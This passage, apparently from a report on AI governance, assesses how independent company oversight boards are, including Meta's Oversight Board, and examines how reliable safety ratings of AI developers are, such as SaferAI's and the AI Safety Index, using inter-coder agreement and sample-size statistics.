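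The score for the final word depends on the kind of decision. The board scores 1.00 on individual posts because Meta must carry out its rulings unless doing so would break the law. On wider policy, the board can only make recommendations, which Meta must respond to publicly but may refuse. This is closest to an override with due process, which scores 0.20. The mean score is therefore 0.71 for individual posts and 0.51 for policy.

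Meta has generally carried out the Oversight Board's binding rulings. By the board's own count, it has also acted on roughly three quarters of more than 300 nonbinding recommendations, but this count includes partial steps and work in progress, and some of the recommendations were very modest. In 2023 the board ruled that Meta had to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents, and recommended suspending his accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend his accounts.

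Meta decides whether to consult its Oversight Board before changing its policies. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without first asking the board, which later criticised the changes as hasty. The company can also withhold information. When the board reviewed Donald Trump's suspension in 2021, the company declined to answer seven of its 46 questions and answered two only in part.

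Funding also gives Meta influence over its Oversight Board. The board's trust protects money Meta has already paid in, but the board needs more when that runs out. Meta added $150 million in 2022. A board funded this way is safer than one with an annual budget because it can get through a year of poor relations with its founder, but it still has to think about the next contribution as the fund shrinks.

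Meta gave its Oversight Board binding power over individual posts, where a decision costs the company almost nothing, but kept control over policy, where outside control would be expensive. The closest equivalent for an AI safety board would be the right to stop one release. Developers may be less willing to grant that right, because delaying a leading model could cost billions.

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council had almost no protection from being dissolved. Google announced its eight members in March 2019 and planned four meetings that year to discuss the ethics of AI. One member withdrew, and more than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove another, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council before it met. Most of the pressure came from employees rather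 than managers, but a charter and fixed terms would have made the council harder to abolish.

Axon, which makes Taser weapons and police body cameras, had an ethics board with more influence. In 2019 the company followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a mass shooting at a school in Texas, Axon's chief executive announced that the company would develop such drones for schools.

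Nine members of the board resigned, and Axon paused the project. Axon had been free to ignore the board's vote, so the threat to its reputation seems to have influenced it more than the board's formal powers did. But by resigning, the members gave up any say in what Axon did next with the project.

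## Are independence ratings based on company charters reliable?

Nobody has yet shown that independence ratings based on company charters are reliable. None of the three best-known ratings of AI developers' safety practices includes a figure for how often different coders agreed, and there are too few developers to test properly whether a high score goes with safer conduct. The raters also make little use of company charters, so their scores are weak evidence of how well a review body is protected from the company it reviews. The scores are more useful for finding commitments that a company has never put in writing.

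### What the raters read

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve developers using only their published safety frameworks. It did not use certificates of incorporation, bylaws, trust agreements or committee charters, and it also left out research papers and model cards (developers' reports on individual models). SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, used all public documents. SaferAI narrowed the scope partly because some companies publish far more than others, which could raise their scores, and because a paper may describe something a company did only once.

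The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on far more material: public documents, news reports, test results and answers to a survey. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, has a panel of seven outside experts grade the companies. The July 2026 edition covers nine companies, five of which answered the survey, and uses evidence up to 3 June.

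AI Lab Watch was a website on which Zach Stein-Perlman scored seven companies using public information about what they did. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining it in September 2025.

The institute's index has an indicator for corporate structure, but it rests on little evidence. For six of the nine companies, the reviewers received little more than the words "For-profit company". Anthropic's entry was a year old, and OpenAI's mentioned the Safety and Security Committee but not its power to halt a release. The other three indicators in the category concern whistleblowing, and each reviewer decides how to weight the four. A company's governance grade could therefore mostly reflect how well it treats employees who report problems.

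The choice of documents can reverse a finding. SaferAI gave OpenAI 25 percent on whether staff can speak up, because OpenAI's framework mentions a whistleblowing policy but does not promise to protect people from retaliation. The Future of Life Institute read the published whistleblowing policy and gave its provisions against retaliation 10 out of 10. Both scores may be accurate for the documents they were based on, but someone who saw only SaferAI's score would wrongly think OpenAI had never promised this protection.

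### How SaferAI scored governance

SaferAI used 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A framework could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. A score of 0 means the framework does not mention the subject, 50 means it covers it moderately well but with important gaps, and 100 means it meets the highest possible standard. Saying that a company "may" do something scores lower than saying that it "will".

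One researcher gave the initial scores for the governance criteria and another for everything else. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency and sound reasoning. SaferAI published a quotation and an explanation for each of the 780 scores.

Anthropic had the highest governance score, at 49 percent, followed by G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, at 38 and OpenAI at 35. The median was 20. Several of the criteria concern bodies that might check management:

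| Criterion | Scores above 10% | Companies at 10% or below |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic 75%; Cohere, G42 and Microsoft 25% | 8 |
| Risk committee of managers | G42 90%; Meta 25% | 10 |
| Internal audit | Microsoft 50%; Anthropic and G42 25% | 9 |
| Risk committee of the board | Naver and OpenAI 90%; Anthropic 25% | 9 |
| Oversight body outside the board | Anthropic 75% | 11 |

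These scores mainly measure whether a framework describes a review body, not whether that body is independent. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group scored 90 percent under the advisory committee criterion, although company leaders appoint its members and can decide without it. SaferAI counted the leaders' power to decide without the group under a separate criterion, on whether anyone can challenge management, and gave OpenAI 50 percent there. None of the 20 governance criteria is mainly about who appoints reviewers, how long they serve or who can dismiss them.

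SaferAI gave Anthropic 75 percent on its criterion for an outside oversight body because Anthropic states in its framework that it consults the Long-Term Benefit Trust and sends it reports. The score would be the same whether or not founders and employees could overrule the trustees. OpenAI got 0 on this criterion, even though a committee of its nonprofit foundation can now stop a release. SaferAI applied its method correctly in both cases, but the relevant rules were in other documents.

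SaferAI acknowledges most of these problems. It warns that a company may do more or less than it promises. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having promised in its framework to share test results. SaferAI also says that it scores whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good, so a company could earn credit for promising an outside audit and then choose an auditor who lacked expertise or independence. It adds that reasonable people could disagree about the line between "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed".

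SaferAI's rating of Anthropic's executive risk officer involved a judgement of this kind. SaferAI gave the post 75 percent, although it could not tell whether the officer is meant to make decisions or to challenge the people who make them. A rater who thought this distinction essential to independence might have given it 25 percent.

SaferAI also helped write one of the frameworks it rated, G42's, which came third overall with 24 percent. The study discloses this in footnotes. G42's high scores may be deserved, since its framework names the members of a governance board and promises an outside audit every year. But people who helped draft a clause know what it was supposed to mean, and may find it clearer than a stranger would. Having outsiders score G42 would have avoided this problem, but a framework written with SaferAI's advice may also match SaferAI's idea of a good framework unusually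 well, whoever scores it.

### Why the ratings disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind

SaferAI placed Meta just above Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute both placed Google DeepMind well ahead:

| Rating | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI, overall | 20% | 21% |
| SaferAI, governance only | 12% | 15% |
| AI Lab Watch, overall | 20% | 5% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026, overall (out of 4.3) | 2.01 | 1.32 |
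| AI Safety Index, July 2026, safety frameworks only | C | C- |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026, governance only | C- | D+ |

SaferAI attributes the difference to what each rater counted. It gave credit only for explicit commitments in the companies' frameworks, and Meta's commitments on modelling threats and monitoring models after release were firmer than Google DeepMind's. The other raters also counted work such as safety research, where Google DeepMind does more. For instance, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26 percent and Meta 0 percent in AI Lab Watch's category for planning for dangerous capabilities.

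The Future of Life Institute's separate grades for safety frameworks support this explanation. In its July 2025 *AI Safety Index*, both companies got a D+ for their frameworks, although Google DeepMind was far ahead overall. A year later, their framework grades differed by only a third of a letter grade.

Scope does not explain all of the disagreement, though. Google DeepMind revised its framework in September 2025, and SaferAI lowered the company's scores on several criteria as a result. For example, the company had replaced the names of three councils with "appropriate governance function" and changed some promises from "will" to "may". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers instead raised the framework's grade, from D+ in July to C+ in the December edition. They may have given more weight to the revision's new material on manipulation and misaligned models than to its vaguer wording.

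Small scoring changes could also reverse SaferAI's ranking of Meta above Google DeepMind. Raising a company from 25 to 50 percent on a criterion of average weight adds about 0.4 points to its overall score, so three such changes in Google DeepMind's favour would have put it ahead of Meta. A one-point difference on this scale means almost nothing, and that includes Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, 34 percent to 33.

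### Measuring agreement between coders

The percentage of matching answers is a poor measure of a rating's reliability, because two coders will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for two coders, corrects for this.

Suppose two coders read 20 clauses in an AI developer's charter and decide, separately, whether each one protects a review body from management:

| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
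|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Coder A: no | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

They agree on 14 clauses, or 70 percent. But each coder says yes to 60 percent of the clauses. If they answered at random at that rate, both would say yes 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both would say no 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree on 52 percent by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining 48 percent that they achieved:

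κ = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.375

Like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A common rule of thumb is to rely on coding only when the value is above about 0.8 and to draw only tentative conclusions between about 0.67 and 0.8, so 0.375 is poor. Twenty clauses are also too few to measure agreement well, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.79. With 240 judgements, the number of governance scores in SaferAI's study, it would run from about 0.25 to 0.50.

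Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one answer is very common, as zeros are in SaferAI's results. Two coders who each gave zero to a random 90 percent of the frameworks would still agree 82 percent of the time. For a scale with seven steps, researchers normally use a weighted kappa, which counts scores of 50 and 75 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 0 and 100.

None of the three ratings publishes kappa or a similar measure of agreement between raters. SaferAI's researchers discussed the scores until disagreements were "minimal", which may have improved the scores but removed the evidence of how much the researchers initially disagreed. Only one person first scored each criterion, so there may never have been two independent sets of scores to compare. Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch by himself. The Future of Life Institute has separate grades from several reviewers, but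 it keeps them confidential and publishes only averages.

Another AI rating was more reliable. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani et al., 2023) scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Two researchers scored the answers separately and agreed about 85 percent of the time. Companies scored yes on 37 percent of the questions on average, so the researchers would have agreed about 53 percent of the time by chance, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.68. Disclosure is probably easier to judge than whether a clause protects a reviewer, so a rating of independence might be less reliable.

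The institute's panel could be more reliable than a single coder even if its members often disagree, because averaging their grades cancels some of their individual errors. If any two reviewers' grades have a correlation of 0.4, the average of seven reviewers' grades has a reliability of about 0.82, where 1 means no random error, and the average of three has a reliability of about 0.67. The institute says that not every reviewer graded every category but does not say how many graded each one, so an outsider cannot tell which figure is closer to the panel's actual reliability.

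Small changes in the grades can still seem important. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026, but its score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28. With five reviewers in each of the six categories, three of them each marking OpenAI a third of a grade lower in one category could cause this drop. Anthropic's governance grade went from A- in July 2025 to B- in December and B the following July, while the panel's information on its corporate structure stayed the same. New evidence on whistleblowing may explain some of these changes, and changes in the reviewers or their standards could explain the rest.

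### What older ratings predicted

Investors have bought ratings of companies' governance for decades. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2010) tested how well several commercial ratings of American companies predicted whether the companies would later correct their accounts, face shareholder lawsuits, earn lower profits or have worse stock returns. The ratings predicted these outcomes weakly or not at all. One of the largest rating firms also advised shareholders how to vote, but its ratings had little connection with its advice.

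A rating that looked for signs of manipulation in companies' accounts was a partial exception, and did somewhat better than ratings based mostly on governance rules. This suggests that evidence of how companies behave adds information that their rules do not, although accounting data might also predict accounting trouble better simply because both concern accounting.

Errors in reading charters can also produce a false result or inflate a real one. In 2003 Gompers, Ishii and Metrick published the G-Index, which counts how many of 24 rules restricting shareholders' rights a company has. They found that in the 1990s an investor who bought the companies with the strongest shareholder rights and bet against those with the weakest would have earned an extra 8.5 percent a year. *Cleaning Corporate Governance* (Frankenreiter, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) examined the original charters of thousands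 of companies and found that more than 80 percent of the G-Index scores were wrong. Correcting them substantially weakened the link between the index and investment returns.

Even careful coders can produce an error rate that high. If a coder has a 6.5 percent chance of getting each of 24 rules wrong, and the mistakes never cancel out, 80 percent of the totals will be wrong (1 − 0.935²⁴). Most would be wrong by only a point or two, but researchers had used these scores for years before anyone checked this many of them against the charters.

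Ratings can also diverge when every rater is trying to measure the same broad quality. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies' ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance in *Aggregate Confusion*. The average correlation between two agencies' ratings was 0.54, and for governance alone it was about 0.30. They attributed 56 percent of the disagreement to measuring the same attributes differently, 38 percent to including different attributes, and 6 percent to weighting them differently. Weights had also mattered little in Mangano's comparison of central bank indices.

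Berg and colleagues also found that an agency which rated a company highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others, even where other agencies did not. The agency's overall impression of the company may have influenced the individual scores. The same could easily happen with AI developers, since the institute's reviewers know which company they are grading and probably already have opinions about it. Anthropic led five of the index's six categories in July 2026. It may have earned all five, but the published averages don't show whether its reputation helped.

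### Twelve companies are too few

Even a perfectly coded rating of AI developers would be very hard to test. Suppose a researcher had a good measure of how safely each company behaves and compared it with the company's rating. For a correlation r between the two to be significant at the 5 percent level, it has to be larger than

t / √(n − 2 + t²)

where n is the number of companies and t is the usual cut-off for that number. For twelve companies t is 2.23, so r has to exceed 0.58:

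| Companies | Smallest significant correlation |
|---|---|
| 7, as in AI Lab Watch | 0.75 |
| 9, as in the AI Safety Index | 0.67 |
| 12, as in SaferAI's study | 0.58 |
| 29 | 0.37 |

A true correlation of 0.5 would make a rating quite useful, but a researcher studying twelve companies would have only about a 40 percent chance of detecting it. An 80 percent chance would require about 29 companies. A significant result from twelve companies would also overstate the correlation, because only observed correlations of at least 0.58 would be significant.

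Coding errors make the problem worse. If the rating has a reliability of 0.6 and the measure of conduct has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.5 will be measured as about 0.35 (0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.8)). Detecting a correlation of that size would take just over 60 companies, several times the number of frontier developers.

Counting releases instead of companies would help less than it seems to. A company's charter is usually the same for all its releases, and the releases resemble one another because the same people make the decisions. Suppose twelve companies each released five models. If the correlation between releases by the same company were 0.8, the 60 releases would provide only about as much information as 14 independent ones.

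It is also hard to establish whether the ratings agree with each other, because SaferAI and the 2026 index have only five companies in common: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The correlation between their overall scores is 0.87, but with five companies that is just short of statistical significance at the 5 percent level. The two ratings are also not independent of each other, because the institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for the index's section on safety frameworks.

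The data are compatible with a strong link between the ratings and conduct or with no link, and will probably remain so for years.

### What imperfect scores are good for

The raters can reasonably reply that nobody has anything better. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he did not "feel great about the numbers" and mostly regarded the scorecard as a collection of information. One commenter asked what a score of 37 percent would mean, and someone in the same discussion defended the numbers as "much better than nothing".

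SaferAI based its scoring criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and a score of 100 percent is an ideal that no AI developer comes close to. A more practical standard is what the study calls the peer ceiling, the score a company would get if it copied the best-scoring commitments from the twelve developers. For governance, the peer ceiling is 75 percent and the median score is 20 percent, so developers could make much stronger commitments by adopting ones their peers have already made.

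Low scores are also likely to be more reliable than middling ones. Coders may disagree over whether a description of an audit deserves 25 or 50 percent, but they can hardly disagree about a framework that never mentions internal audit. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored 0 on internal audit. All twelve scored 0 on a commitment to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference or suppression. This may be the study's most useful result on independence, because it gives evaluators, legislators and employees a specific commitment to ask for.

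Raters still have to check other documents for a commitment missing from a company's charter, because it may appear elsewhere, as with OpenAI's policy on retaliation. If raters overlook such a document, the company can easily correct them by pointing to it, but if none exists, the criticism stands.

Scoring successive versions by the same criteria also makes it easier to notice when a company weakens a promise. SaferAI found that xAI committed in its February 2025 draft to letting outside teams test its safeguards, but in the August version said only that it "may" give such teams fuller versions of its publications.

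SaferAI cites research suggesting that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially if their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. Pressure from public ratings could also lead a company to add impressive clauses to its charter that it doesn't intend to follow. A rating based only on documents would reward it for doing so.

### How to build a better rating

A better rating of independence would start with a complete list of the documents that govern each review body: the company's certificate of incorporation and bylaws, the committee's charter, any trust or voting agreement, and agreements with regulators. The rater would then record which documents the company had published. If any were missing, the rater could calculate the lowest and highest scores the body might get.

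With the codes given earlier, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would score between 0.31 and 0.81 on the central bank scales, because its rules on tenure and dismissal are unknown. Anthropic's trust would have a narrower range, from 0.30 to 0.55, because only its rule on dismissal is unknown. The ranges overlap, so the rater should not rank the two bodies. Publishing ranges would also give companies a reason to release the missing documents, at least if those documents contain good rules.

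Two coders should then score every clause without seeing each other's answers. At least one should be a lawyer, since much of the difficulty is in how clauses interact with the general law. The rater should publish how often the coders agreed on each item before discussing their differences, because a single overall figure can hide disagreement about dismissal.

Coders should ideally not know which company wrote a clause. Removing names will only partly hide the company's identity, because anyone who follows the field will recognise a trust that elects a company's directors. Having each coder score one rule for all companies before moving to the next would still help, because a good impression of a company's audit clause would be less likely to affect the score for its dismissal clause.

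The raters' own interests also matter. An organisation that has advised a company should let others score that company. The Future of Life Institute gives companies credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against developing superintelligence. Both facts may be worth knowing, but a company's opinion of the rater's campaign should not affect its score for independence or transparency.

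Companies should have a chance to correct mistakes in their ratings, within limits. When ten developers saw their draft scores in the transparency index, eight contested them and argued for an average of 8.75 more points, according to Fortune (2023). Some of these objections may have been right. But companies rarely complain that a score is too high, so corrections will tend to raise scores unless the rater also looks for scores that should be lower. If the rater published each change and the reason for it, readers could judge whether the company had supplied a fact or just applied pressure.

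Scores should also carry a date and a version number. SaferAI's score of 34 percent for Anthropic applies to a policy from May 2025. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026 with one that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

The most valuable addition would be a record of companies' conduct, which some researchers have begun to score. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared companies' publicly disclosed behaviour with eight promises they had made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 52 percent. These scores still depend on what each company chooses to disclose. They are consistent with OpenAI's 33 percent from SaferAI, because keeping a modest promise is easier than meeting a standard borrowed from nuclear power.

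A record of conduct could include each time a review body asked for a delay and what management did next, each finding that a company asked an outside evaluator to remove, and each reviewer who left before the end of a term. The rater should keep this record separate from the score for written rules, because combining them would make it impossible to test whether the rules predict conduct. It would also help to publish the scores first, with a prediction, such as that management will overrule the lowest-scoring bodies most often. With so few companies, one round of predictions would provide little evidence, but several years of results would be much more convincing than a correlation found afterwards.
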